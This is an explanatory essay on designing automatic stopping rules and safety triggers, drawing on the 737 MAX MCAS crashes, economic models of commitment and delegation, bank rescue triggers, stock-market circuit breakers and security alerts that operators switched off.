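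In October 2018 engineers fitted a replacement sensor with a 21-degree error to a Lion Air 737 MAX. MCAS activated repeatedly on the next flight, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. The pilots stopped it with switches that cut power to the stabilizer's motor, and landed at their destination. They didn't report using the switches, and a different crew took the aircraft up the next morning. As soon as the flaps retracted, automatic trim moved the stabilizer nose-down for about ten seconds, from 6.1 to 3.8 units. Five seconds of trim in the other direction brought it back to only 4.7. The crew faced several alarms at once and never identified the stabilizer as the problem. Neither the flight manual nor their training had mentioned MCAS. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

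The cutout switches worked only if the crew realized it needed them. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that Boeing had followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer. After the crash, the FAA concluded from the earlier flight that an average crew with no warning could diagnose and handle the failure. One success was weak evidence for this, since the next crew had failed. In November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to use a revised emergency procedure. Four months later a second 737 MAX, which also had a false sensor reading, crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people.

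The redesign changed every part of the rule:

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One sensor | Two sensors, with readings no more than 5.5 degrees apart |
| Authority | A further increment each time, wherever the stabilizer already was | A limit that leaves pilots able to control the aircraft with the column alone |
| Repetition | Possible five seconds after each use of the trim switches | Once per event, until the angle falls well below the threshold |
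| Override | Trim switches, which also reset MCAS, or cutout switches | The same switches without the reset, or the column alone |
| Expiry | Could continue as long as the false reading did | Off for the rest of the flight if the sensors disagree or MCAS reaches its limit |

The redesigned MCAS would have switched off on the Lion Air aircraft, whose sensor readings differed by 21 degrees. The FAA also required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure, which is a sensible test for any override.

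For MCAS, L was small because pilots can fly the aircraft without it, although regulations require the column to feel heavy enough. F was enormous because a false activation could kill everyone on board. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* argues that very few changes were needed to make a false activation harmless. If so, limiting the response was at least as important as improving the trigger.

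Boeing says the new MCAS turns on only if both sensors agree, but according to the FAA, it keeps operating on one sensor if the aircraft detects an electrical failure in the other. The FAA considers a second failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and the new limits would restrict any false activation to a single command. F is therefore now low enough that a weaker trigger is acceptable.

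The limit on repetition matters even for mild responses. If a faulty detector restricted the same harmless session ten times, at 5 units each, the total loss would equal that of one wrongful stop. A repeated alarm from a stuck sensor also doesn't justify repeating the response, because it is the same mistaken evidence.

### When a response should expire

A response can lapse after a fixed time or hold until somebody lifts it. The emergency stop on a factory machine holds, because a machine that restarted by itself could crush the person who had stopped it. Under the US Clean Air Act, by contrast, the environmental regulator can issue an emergency order without going to court if a lawsuit would take too long, but the order lasts at most sixty days. Expiry is most useful when the loss from a wrongful stop grows with time, because the people in charge must then justify extending it. It is dangerous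 when the hazard may outlast the deadline and there may be nobody watching.

The damage from a response can continue after the response expires. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. When a court blocked the order, the department withdrew it and issued another with the same effect. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and that two drilling companies later went bankrupt, though the spill itself may have contributed. An estimate of F that covered only six months of lost drilling would have been too low.

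### Who may restart, and on what evidence

A stopped system usually raises no alarms, whether or not the danger remains, so the absence of alarms is poor evidence that restarting is safe. Somebody has to inspect the system, test it or run it under restrictions to find out.

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, and lifted the order on November 18, 2020. Before an aircraft could return to service, its operator had to install the new software, make the other required changes and test both angle-of-attack sensors with a device that held them at known angles. US airline pilots had to complete special training. The FAA lifted the order before the Ethiopian investigation finished because it wanted proof that the aircraft was safe, not a complete account of the crash.

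The March 2019 order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX set no date for the aircraft's return. Many of the conditions for ending the grounding emerged only later, so nobody could have known them at the start. Boeing began by changing how MCAS activated and reset. The FAA then widened the review and found an unlikely computer failure that would have required quick action by the pilots, as well as wiring that broke a 2007 rule. These were real defects, so the extra time had some value. The 2013 order grounding the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents was more specific. It required operators to modify the battery system by an approved method before flying again.

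Without restart conditions, a short stop can easily become a long one. Whoever lifts a stop will be blamed if the danger returns, but hardly anyone is blamed for waiting another day. An agreed test gives that person a way to show that restarting was reasonable. Restart conditions also affect when the rule should act. The 4.8% threshold is based on a wrongful stop costing 50 units because somebody soon lifts it. If the stop cost 50 units a day and lasted a month, F would be 1,500 and the threshold would rise to 60%. A company without restart conditions, like the parties to the June withdrawal of Fable 5, therefore can't know whether its trigger is set correctly.

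The rules should also specify who can authorize a restart. *From Emergence to Reversibility* recommends restoring a function only under fresh authorization and the current safety specification, so that approvals from before the stop don't carry over. People gave those approvals before they knew about the problem. When several authorities have imposed a stop, each may set its own conditions for lifting it. European regulators grounded the 737 MAX a day before the FAA did. Ten weeks after the FAA lifted its order, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) set out the conditions for flying the aircraft in the EU.

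### A lower threshold for resuming

If a rule restarts a system automatically, using the same threshold for stopping and resuming can make it switch back and forth. Suppose a crane stops when the wind exceeds 50 km/h. Readings taken every ten minutes are 48, 51, 49, 52, 49, 51, 47, 43, 39 and 38. Two possible rules give these results:

| Rule | Stops | Idle time |
|---|---|---|
| Stop above 50, resume below 50 | 3 | 30 minutes |
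| Stop above 50, resume below 40 | 1 | 70 minutes |

Using a lower threshold for resuming than for stopping is called hysteresis. Here it prevents two stops but adds 40 idle minutes, so it is worthwhile if each stop and restart is worse than 20 idle minutes. It also keeps the crane still during brief lulls between gusts. If restarting were quick and safe, a single threshold might be better.

The redesigned 737 MAX uses hysteresis in two places. MCAS can activate again only after the angle of attack falls far enough below the level that triggers it. In some modes, the autopilot disconnects when the aircraft slows to the speed at which a stall warning shakes the control column. Pilots generally can't re-engage it in the same mode until the aircraft speeds up to the top of a caution band above that speed.

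The gap between the stop and restart thresholds should be larger than the signal's ordinary fluctuations, but not so large that normal conditions rarely allow a restart. At a site where the wind seldom falls below 35 km/h, a crane that could resume only below 30 km/h might stand idle for days after a single gust.

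## Why bind oneself before the alarm sounds

A company could work out its threshold, response and restart conditions in advance and still leave the decision to whoever is on duty when the alarm sounds. That person could use the same formulas and might have better information. Even when there are hours to decide, so speed is not a concern, the company may have a reason to take the choice away, because the person on duty may predictably choose something other than what the company now wants. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if its makers will want to depart from it when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

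### Good plans that nobody wants to carry out

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, describe a flood plain where a government wants nobody to build. If it could commit to never building dams there, people would stay away and the dams would be unnecessary. But once houses are there, protecting them is better than letting them flood. People know this, so they build houses and the government then builds dams. Each decision is the best one available at the time, yet the government ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid.

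The same thing happens with inflation, as in a model from Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2003), *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expected, and each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point. The central bank wants to minimize the sum of the squares of unemployment and inflation. If people expect no inflation, the bank's best choice is to create 2.5%, which cuts unemployment to 2.5% and the sum from 25 to 12.5. But people foresee this and demand higher wages. The bank stops surprising them only when they expect 5% inflation. It then delivers 5%, unemployment is still 5%, and the sum is 50, twice what it would be if the bank could not create inflation.

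Kydland and Prescott insist that such policymakers need not be short-sighted, stupid or evil. The problem comes from other people's expectations, so the argument applies only when someone may anticipate the response to an alarm, such as an attacker or an enemy whom a state hopes to deter. It doesn't apply to shutting down a boiler.

For the boiler, the case for binding has to rest on a change in the person who decides. Schelling's *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) describes a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to save his life. Ahab understands the danger and begs them to stop, but afterwards he bears them no grudge. Schelling is concerned with decisions where people know their preferences will be different when the time comes, and want to act on their present ones. He would pay extra for a hotel room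 with the television disconnected, because he knows he will want to watch the late film. This differs from an ordinary change of taste, as when someone books a skiing holiday in summer to satisfy the preferences they will have in winter.

The standard image of binding oneself comes from Homer, whom Schelling (1980) quotes at the start of *The intimate contest for self-command*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he blocks his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him up. The philosopher Jon Elster built a theory of imperfect rationality around this story. According to Schelling, Elster suggests that usually one "self" plans ahead and restricts another that thinks only of the present, and that this is a reason to side with the planner.

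Something similar can happen with an alarm. When a company writes its rule, F, the cost of a wrongful stop, is a figure in a spreadsheet. Once the alarm sounds, F may seem much larger to the person on duty, who will have to face angry customers if the stop turns out to be a mistake, while the harm it might prevent is still only a probability.

### What a biased decision loses

Suppose an alarm in the invented system means a session has a 10% probability of being harmful. With L at 1,000 and F at 50, letting the session run has an expected loss of 100 units, and stopping it has an expected loss of 45. But if the person on duty treats a wrongful stop as four times as bad as it is, they will stop a session only when the probability of harm exceeds 200/1,200, or 16.7%, so they let this one run. A rule that stops it automatically saves an expected 55 units per alarm. A smaller bias might do no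 damage, because the decision for this alarm changes only if the person exaggerates F by a factor of more than 2.2.

The person on duty may also know something that the rule doesn't take into account, such as a customer's explanation for some odd activity. Suppose this late information clears some of the false positives and never clears a real danger. The expected losses per alarm are then:

| False positives cleared | Probability of danger in the rest | Rule that always stops | Person who feels F as 200 | Person who feels F as 50 |
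|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 45 | 100 | 45 |
| 30% | 13.7% | 45 | 100 | 31.5 |
| 50% | 18.2% | 45 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 80% | 35.7% | 45 | 9 | 9 |

If the information rules out less than about 44% of false positives, it is useless, because the biased person still lets every session run. Above that threshold, the remaining alarms are strong enough evidence to overcome the bias, so the person stops the sessions that triggered them and does better than the rule.

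If the company could check the information that arrives late, it could write it into the rule and wouldn't have to choose between rules and discretion. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, make the same point about saving money, where a contract could include terms for any need that an outsider could verify. The trade-off arises from information that only the person deciding has.

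This all assumes that the company's calm estimate of F is right. The longer Schelling thought about Ahab, the less sure he became that the calm judgement is the right one. He had expected that in Ahab's place he would thank anyone who held him down, but then noticed that he was not the one facing the iron. He also doubted that thanking people afterwards would prove they had done right. In the invented system, stopping at a probability of 10% is correct only if F is below 111 units. If the person on duty is right that F is 200, following the rule loses 180 units per alarm, while letting the session run loses 100. The people who choose a detector are often not the people it interrupts, so the estimate made in advance may well be worse than the one made on duty.

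### Limits that leave some choice

A rule can also limit the person's choice without removing it. Economists study this in models of delegation, the first of which Bengt Holmström published in 1977. In these models, a principal leaves a decision to an agent who knows more about the situation but wants something slightly different. The principal can't pay the agent for choosing well and can only forbid some options. Kleiner explains in *Optimal delegation* that a main result of this literature identifies when the principal should let the agent choose freely within an interval. Economists have used it to explain spending caps for managers and price ceilings for monopolists.

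In the simplest version, all situations are equally likely, the bias is constant and the loss is the square of the error. Suppose the right strength of response to an alarm lies anywhere from 0 to 100. The operator knows the right strength but always prefers something weaker. The best rule is then a minimum strength equal to the operator's bias, with free choice above it. The average losses are:

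| | Operator prefers 20 points weaker | Operator prefers 40 points weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 347 | 1,173 |
| Free choice above the best minimum | 293 | 747 |
| Response always 50 | 833 | 833 |

With the smaller bias, fixing the response in advance is far worse than letting the operator choose freely, because the operator's knowledge improves the response more than the bias harms it. With the larger bias, fixing the response is better than free choice but still worse than setting only a minimum. Once the bias reaches 50 points, the best minimum is 50 and the operator never wants to go above it, so the minimum in effect fixes the response.

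Amador and colleagues found the same kind of rule for people who expect to be tempted. In their model, someone divides a sum between spending now and saving. The person learns how much they need to spend now only when the time comes, and nobody else can observe it. In advance, the person gives saving its full weight, but at the moment of choice gives it only a fraction, β. The best restriction always includes a minimum level of saving. Often a minimum alone is the best rule, provided that larger needs don't become rare too abruptly. When β is 0.8, for example, a need 1% larger can be at most about 6% rarer, among needs small enough that the minimum doesn't bind. If this condition fails, a minimum alone is not the best rule.

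Suppose needs are spread evenly from half to one and a half times the average, and each doubling of spending or saving adds the same amount of satisfaction. With β at 0.8, the person should have to save at least 44% of the money, and this minimum binds in half of all cases. With β at 0.6, the minimum is 48% and binds in 86% of cases. With β at 0.5 or below, the person should have to save half the money regardless of need.

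The minimum exists because anyone can claim a special need. A moderate request to spend might be genuine, since someone with a greater need and no temptation would ask for the same amount. But some requests are too large for any possible need to justify, and refusing those loses nothing. For alarms, this suggests letting the operator judge weak ones and making the stop compulsory once the evidence is too strong for any plausible explanation to outweigh.

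Athey and colleagues apply the idea to central banks. The public sets wages first, then the bank privately learns something about the economy and chooses the rate of inflation. Under a technical condition on how that information is distributed, the best rule is a fixed cap on inflation, with free choice below it. The more the bank stands to gain from surprising people with inflation, the lower the cap should be, until the bank has no discretion left.

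That result depends on the model. Waki, Dennis and Fujiwara (2014), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy in a New Keynesian Model with Private Information*, use a model in which the best rule depends on what the bank promised in the previous period. The right amount of discretion then changes over time and never settles at zero. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, corrected two of the results on saving and showed that the best arrangement can include deliberate waste even when only two levels of need are possible.

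These models also assume that whoever writes the rule knows the direction and size of the bias. An operator who panics and stops too many sessions needs an upper limit on the response, not a minimum. Armstrong (1995), in *Delegation and Discretion*, adds that the writer of a rule may not know whether the agent is trustworthy. A limit that restrains a bad agent also prevents a good one from using what they know.

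### Exits that have a price

A rule can also keep some flexibility if people may break it but face a penalty for doing so. In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann modelled a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. This lowers average inflation, but the banker does too little to fight recessions. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, but incurs a penalty if it does. In ordinary times the penalty outweighs the benefit of dismissal, so the banker is safe. In an extreme recession the benefit would outweigh the penalty, so the banker gives way just enough to keep the job. The best rule in this model is thus strict for ordinary shocks and flexible for extreme ones, and the government never has to dismiss the banker.

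The invented system could have this kind of exit. Suppose the 10% alarm stops a session automatically, but the person on duty can cancel the stop by writing a report that takes 40 units' worth of work. Late information shows that 30% of the false positives are clearly harmless. In those cases the person will write the report, because a wrongful stop feels like a loss of 200 units. In the remaining cases, stopping feels like an expected loss of 173 units, and letting the session run feels like an expected loss of 137. Cancelling seems to gain only 36 units, which is less than the 40 the report takes, so the report isn't worth writing.

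| | Expected loss per alarm |
|---|---|
| Person on duty decides freely | 100 |
| Automatic stop with no exit | 45 |
| Automatic stop, cancelled by a 40-unit report | 42.3 |
| Automatic stop, cancelled by a 40-unit fine | 31.5 |

The fine does better because the company keeps the money, while the work on the report is wasted. Either way, the company benefits from the person's private information without checking it. But if the fine or report is set below 36 units, the person would cancel every stop, and a report above 50 wastes more than the wrongful stop it prevents. Ambrus and Egorov (2009), in *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, show that pointless paperwork can be part of the best contract, even though the employer has to make the job attractive enough for someone to accept it.

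An exit is more dangerous when other people react to the prospect of it. If currency traders expect a government to abandon a fixed exchange rate, they demand higher interest rates, which make the rate harder to defend. The government may then give up in a crisis it could have survived. But heavier penalties for exit lead policymakers to avoid strong commitments, according to Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*.

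### What makes a commitment hold

When no late information arrives, the person on duty perceives an expected loss of 180 units from stopping the session and 100 from letting it run. Breaking the rule therefore seems to save 80 units. A commitment works only if it makes breaking the rule impossible or adds a penalty of more than 80 units.

If a machine cuts the power without asking for confirmation, the operator can't give in to an angry customer and stop it. But somebody has to be able to repair and adjust the machine, and that person can usually also disable it. An operator who can't cancel a stop may still be able to raise the cutoff so that the alarm doesn't sound next time. The more thoroughly the company blocks such changes, the harder it becomes to correct a real fault.

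The law supports such commitments less than one might expect. Schelling points out that nobody can make a legally binding promise to themselves, because whoever receives a promise can also release the person who made it. In the United States, a patient can ask a clinic to keep him until he loses weight, but the clinic can't hold him if he changes his mind. A recruit can bind himself by joining the army, but only because the army has its own interest in keeping him. If a company writes a stopping rule only for itself, the rule is what Schelling calls a vow, and no court will enforce it. The company could put the rule in a contract with its customers, but they may dislike interruptions as much as it does and gladly release it. A regulator has more reason to enforce the rule, but it must first learn that the alarm has sounded.

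The law can also impose a delay. Schelling mentions legislatures that must read a bill twice and offices that issue marriage licences only in the daytime. Such delays protect people from impulses that don't last. When an alarm triggers a stop, the delay should usually apply to cancelling the stop, since delaying the stop itself would let a real danger continue.

A third party can hold the authority to act, as Ulysses' crew did and as a monitoring committee does in some clinical trials. This fails if the third party gives in to persuasion or if the person under pressure can replace them. Schelling asks whether a friend who has promised to restrain someone should obey when that person later withdraws the request. A friend who always obeys the latest instruction offers no commitment. Ulysses' crew avoided this problem because they could not hear him, but they also could not have heard a good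 reason to untie him. Third parties can also be biased. For example, a safety officer who gets blamed for missed dangers but never for wrongful stops will stop too often.

Reputation can enforce a commitment without a machine or court, and public pledges by AI developers to pause their work depend heavily on it. *Credible Forward Guidance* examines a central bank that promises to keep interest rates low for some time after a crisis, although it will later be tempted to raise them. Fear of losing its reputation may not make the bank keep the ideal promise, but it can sustain a shorter period of low rates. How much this fear can sustain depends on how long the damage to the bank's reputation would last. Reputation is therefore least useful for a rule that applies once in a decade, a breach that nobody outside would notice, or a manager who is about to leave.

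An unreliable commitment can still be worth having. In *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003) treat commitment as a matter of degree by assuming that the central bank breaks its commitment with a constant probability. If the person on duty in the invented system broke the rule a quarter of the time, the expected loss per alarm would be about 59 units, compared with 45 if the rule always held and 100 under free choice.

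A rule can also fail without anybody breaking it. People who find it inconvenient can raise the cutoff, narrow the definition of a harmful session, or replace the test with one the system is more likely to pass. Each change may be justified, because a rule should improve as evidence comes in, so an attempt to avoid the rule is hard to distinguish from an honest correction. Timing can be a clue, since a change made just before the old rule would have stopped something deserves more suspicion than one made when no stop was expected.

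Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that any departure is obvious, and a slow process for changing them except in emergencies. They suggest that the US Congress could pass economic rules that take effect two years later. The delay works because people who don't know what situation they will face then can't tailor the rule to it. It also keeps a faulty rule in force for two years, which may be tolerable for tax rates but is a long time to keep a bad trigger on new technology. The emergency exception would need its own definition, or people could use it for every change.

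### Cases nobody foresaw

People usually object to binding rules because nobody can foresee every situation. Halac and Yared say of government budgets that no fiscal constitution can prescribe a policy for every shock, so some discretion may be best. Schelling imagines a smoker who has arranged to pay a heavy penalty for smoking and then learns that he is dying of something else. Someone who has asked the state to take away their driving licence may need to drive in an emergency. Schelling doubts that it is easy to design a way out of a commitment that was meant to have none. At Lac-Mégantic, the firefighters followed an instruction that made sense for a burning locomotive but not for one whose engine was keeping the brakes on.

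The best reply is that a rule only has to do better on average than the choice people would actually make without it, even if it is sometimes wrong. In the invented system, the rule saves 55 units per alarm compared with the biased person. Suppose one alarm in 100 comes in a situation nobody foresaw, where stopping the session does extra harm. The rule is still better on average unless that extra harm exceeds 5,500 units, more than five times the harm the alarm is meant to prevent.

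This reply works only if the bias is real. A person who judged F correctly would do as well as the rule on this alarm, and better with any late information. The factor of four was an assumption, and the models of delegation and temptation also assume the bias. A company can look for evidence of it in records of past alarms. If its staff regularly let sessions run when the probability of harm is 10%, they are acting as if a wrongful stop did at least 111 units of damage. The company can then ask them why. They may be giving in to pressure, or they may know about damage that the people who wrote the rule left out.

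The 5,500 units are also an average over cases that, by definition, nobody has listed, so a company can't be confident of staying below that figure. But it can limit the harm from a mistaken stop by choosing a reversible response. A binding rule is therefore easiest to defend when it triggers a short provisional stop. When the response is permanent, the case is stronger for letting a person refuse to carry it out, with a penalty large enough to discourage routine refusals.

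## How people change their behaviour around a known trigger

A binding rule is predictable, so people can react to the response before it happens. Unlike the pressure in a boiler, a share price depends on what traders expect, including what they expect a regulator to do about the price. A rule triggered by a share price therefore changes that price. It may push the price away from the trigger and hide a real danger, or pull it towards the trigger and help cause the event the rule responds to.

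### A price that includes the rescue

Many economists want bank supervisors to watch the market prices of banks' shares and debt, because traders may collectively know things that supervisors don't. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) shows why this can fail. Suppose a supervisor wants to rescue any bank worth less than 100 but no others, because rescues are costly. A rescue adds 20 to a bank's value. Traders know what each bank is worth, but the supervisor sees only the price.

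If traders expect the supervisor to rescue every bank that needs help and no others, they will pay 110 for a bank worth 90, because the rescue will raise its value to 110. They will also pay 110 for a sound bank that is already worth 110. Any price between 100 and 120 could therefore belong to either a weak bank or a sound one.

A simple rule to rescue any bank whose price falls below 100 doesn't work. In this example, a rescue adds 20 to a bank's value. If traders expect a bank worth 90 to be rescued, its price is 110 and the rule doesn't trigger a rescue. If they expect no rescue, its price is 90 and the rule triggers one. The traders are wrong either way, and the same is true for any bank worth between 80 and 100. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown of trade, in which dealers stop quoting prices because they would lose money.

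The supervisor can avoid this problem if its inspectors' largest possible error is less than half of what a rescue adds. If they can value a bank to within 8 units, they will put the weak bank between 82 and 98 and the sound one between 102 and 118. The price then narrows the possibilities to two, and the inspection shows which is right. If the inspectors can be wrong by 12, the ranges overlap and some cases remain unclear. Market prices can therefore supplement inspections but can't replace them, even though the model assumes that traders know everything about the bank.

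Real prices show some evidence of this effect. Bond and colleagues cite a finding that the debt of weaker banks rises in price after an unexpectedly bad inspection, as it would if traders expected the supervisor to step in. Other studies they cite found that debt prices reflect a bank's risk only weakly when a government is likely to support the debtholders.

The difficulty arises only if the supervisor's response raises the share price. If the supervisor instead forced weak banks to sell assets cheaply to repay depositors, the banks' shares would fall further, and a low price would always mean a weak bank.

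Expected rescues can also reduce the information that reaches the market. If a trader discovers that a bank is weak, the trader profits from selling its shares only if the price later falls, and a rescue may prevent the fall. Bond and Goldstein (2015) find in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* that a government should sometimes commit to relying less on prices, because its policy affects how informative prices are.

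### Debt that turns into shares

Some banks issue contingent capital, debt that turns into shares when the bank is in trouble. The conversion reduces what the bank owes without using public money. But if the trigger is the bank's share price, traders have to predict whether the debt will convert in order to price the shares.

Suppose a bank has 100 shares and 100 units of this debt, which converts if the share price is 5 or less. The result depends on how many new shares the debtholders receive:

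| New shares | Assets left after other debts | Share price without conversion | Share price with conversion | Consistent outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 620 | 5.20 | 4.77 | Either |
| 20 | 620 | 5.20 | 5.17 | No conversion |
| 20 | 590 | 4.90 | 4.92 | Conversion |
| 10 | 590 | 4.90 | 5.36 | Neither |

With 30 new shares, conversion takes value from the existing shareholders, so the price falls below 5 and triggers conversion if traders expect it, but stays above 5 if they don't. With 10 new shares, conversion benefits the existing shareholders, so expecting it raises the price and prevents it, as with the rescued bank. With 20 new shares, the shares are worth exactly the 100 units of debt at a price of 5, so nobody gains or loses at the trigger and only one outcome is consistent.

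Sundaresan and Wang (2015), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger*, argued that there is a single equilibrium only if nobody expects conversion to transfer value. This would be a serious limitation, because conversion terms that transfer no value can't penalize managers for taking excessive risks. But Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019), in *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, found an error that invalidates the first theorem in the 2015 paper. The error doesn't affect the arithmetic in the table, but that arithmetic covers a single moment and doesn't show what happens when people trade continuously.

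Two possible prices also create an opportunity for manipulation. In the first row, conversion gives the debtholders shares worth 143 in place of debt worth 100, so they would gain by pushing the share price below 5. *Market Based Mechanisms* (2021) warns generally that policies tied to market outcomes may be vulnerable to manipulation.

### Circuit breakers and the magnet effect

Stock exchanges provide the best evidence on how people behave near a known trigger. A market-wide circuit breaker halts all trading after a steep fall in prices. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes each time the S&P 500 share index reaches 7% or 13% below the previous day's close. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. US exchanges first adopted circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index had fallen 22.6% in a day.

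Critics suspect that a circuit breaker pulls prices towards its trigger, which they call the magnet effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed in a model that traders may bring sales forward to complete them before a halt, which makes prices swing more. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) modelled how shares become riskier to own as a halt approaches, because investors can't adjust their holdings during the halt, however bad the news. Some investors sell, and the price has to fall far enough to attract buyers who will accept the risk. The fall brings the trigger closer, which makes others want to sell. An earlier version of the paper (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) found that having a circuit breaker makes the market more likely to reach the triggering price.

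China's experience fits this account. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that China introduced a circuit breaker with a 5% threshold in January 2016, that it halted trading on two of its first four days, and that the authorities abolished it soon afterwards. A US advisory subcommittee later cited evidence that selling in China had intensified as falls neared a second threshold, at 7%, because traders wanted to sell before trading stopped. But Chinese share prices were already volatile, so a 5% trigger would have produced frequent halts even if nobody had reacted to it.

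The first US market-wide trading halt came on October 27, 1997, when the triggers were falls of 350 and 550 points in the Dow. Because the index had risen, 350 points was only 4.54%, a fall that had occurred on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. and resumed at 3:06. Within 24 minutes the index fell another 200 points, reaching the second trigger, and the market closed for the day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and trading firms wrote at the request of the US securities regulator, says the closeness of the two triggers and the threat of closure may have added to the selling.

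Chen and colleagues also tested their model on trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market came closer to the trigger, prices became more volatile, further falls became more likely and trading increased. Volatility also rose faster near the trigger, as the model predicts. This is better evidence than a few dramatic days, but steep falls tend to increase volatility even without a circuit breaker, so it is hard to tell how much the rule contributed.

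The current US triggers operated for the first time in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread:

| Date | Time of the 7% halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect, meaning a rush to sell as a halt approaches, at 7% or 13%. It pointed out that the index fell 6.07% on March 11 without reaching 7%, and came within a percentage point of 13% on March 16 without reaching it. It drew no conclusion about the 20% trigger, which the market has never approached under the current rules. The World Federation of Exchanges reported in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* that traders tended to hold back just before the halts.

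Exchanges have an interest in defending their own rules, and the March halts are a weak test of the magnet effect. On three of the four days, prices had already fallen overnight and trading stopped within six minutes of the 9:30 open, so investors had little time to react to an approaching trigger. March 18 was the only day the market fell gradually, reaching the 7% trigger over a couple of hours. The halts also lasted only 15 minutes, which gives traders much less reason to rush than if they expected the market to close for the day. The results are therefore compatible with a strong magnet effect at the 20% trigger.

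*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and trading costs rose immediately after the March 2020 halts, but that the halts also encouraged people to buy the shares that had fallen most and helped to stabilize the market overall. *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (1993) found that circuit breakers in a small stock market reduced the initial loss during the 1987 crash but did not affect where prices ended up. Chen told Vereckey that he saw no obvious signs of a malfunctioning market in March 2020, and that it would probably have been fine without the halts.

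He recommends wider thresholds for more volatile markets, and triggers based on direct evidence of disorderly trading as well as a fall in prices. If the magnet effect is real, a tight trigger produces more false positives than expected from past price movements, because those movements took place without that effect.

### Bank capital and late signals

Rule-makers can avoid feedback from market prices by using a signal that traders don't set. US law does this for banks. Under a system called prompt corrective action, set up by a 1991 act, regulators must respond as a bank's capital (its assets minus its debts) falls. A bank that falls below the minimum must limit its growth and submit a plan for raising more capital, and it faces stronger restrictions if its capital keeps falling. Once its tangible equity, a strict measure of capital, falls to 2% of its assets, regulators generally have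 90 days to close the bank or justify doing something else. Congress wanted to stop regulators from delaying action in the hope that a bank would recover, as they had with failing savings institutions in the 1980s.

A bank's reported capital ratio is a late signal because it doesn't reflect losses until the bank recognizes them. Suppose a bank reports assets of 1,000 and capital of 80, a comfortable 8%, but will eventually lose 70 on loans it still counts at full value. Its true capital is 10, or about 1% of its remaining assets. The bank's managers influence when those losses appear in the accounts. If recognizing them would trigger restrictions, the managers have a reason to delay, so the reported ratio may be least reliable just above the threshold.

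The US Government Accountability Office reviewed the system in 2011, after a wave of bank failures. Every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed had caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund, which the rule was meant to protect. The office concluded that problems with loans, earnings or management usually appear before capital falls, and that by the time capital falls a bank may be beyond recovery, so it recommended adding other indicators. Regulators saw some benefit in the existing rule because it encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly.

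Market prices react sooner than reported capital, but they may already reflect investors' expectation of a rescue. This is a reason to use both measures, since a bank whose shares have collapsed while its reported capital looks healthy deserves an inspection.

### When operators switch the automation off

The people who run an automatic system also react to its trigger, and they can often disable the system's response. In 2013 attackers installed malware on the network of Target, a US retailer, to steal customers' card details. Target had recently bought a $1.6 million detection system, which recognized the malware and raised an alarm. Staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to the security team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off.

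Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, recount the case and describe Target's configuration as not unusual. They explain that most security centres avoid automatic responses that could disrupt the business, because their tools raise so many false alarms, but they don't establish that this was Target's reason. In their survey of 20 security staff, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and 2 disagreed, while 18 thought a human had to take part in detecting and assessing threats. The sample was small and not random, and an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts didn't consider false positives a major problem.

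Interviews with 21 practitioners suggest an explanation for the disagreement. Most of what people call false positives were what analysts call benign triggers, meaning the tool correctly found what it was looking for, but there was a legitimate reason for it. For example, a tool may flag an outdated version of Java that the company keeps because an old system needs it. Some analysts don't count this as a false alarm, but an automatic response that deleted the outdated version would still break the old system. A detector's advertised error rate may therefore greatly understate how many wrongful interventions it would cause.

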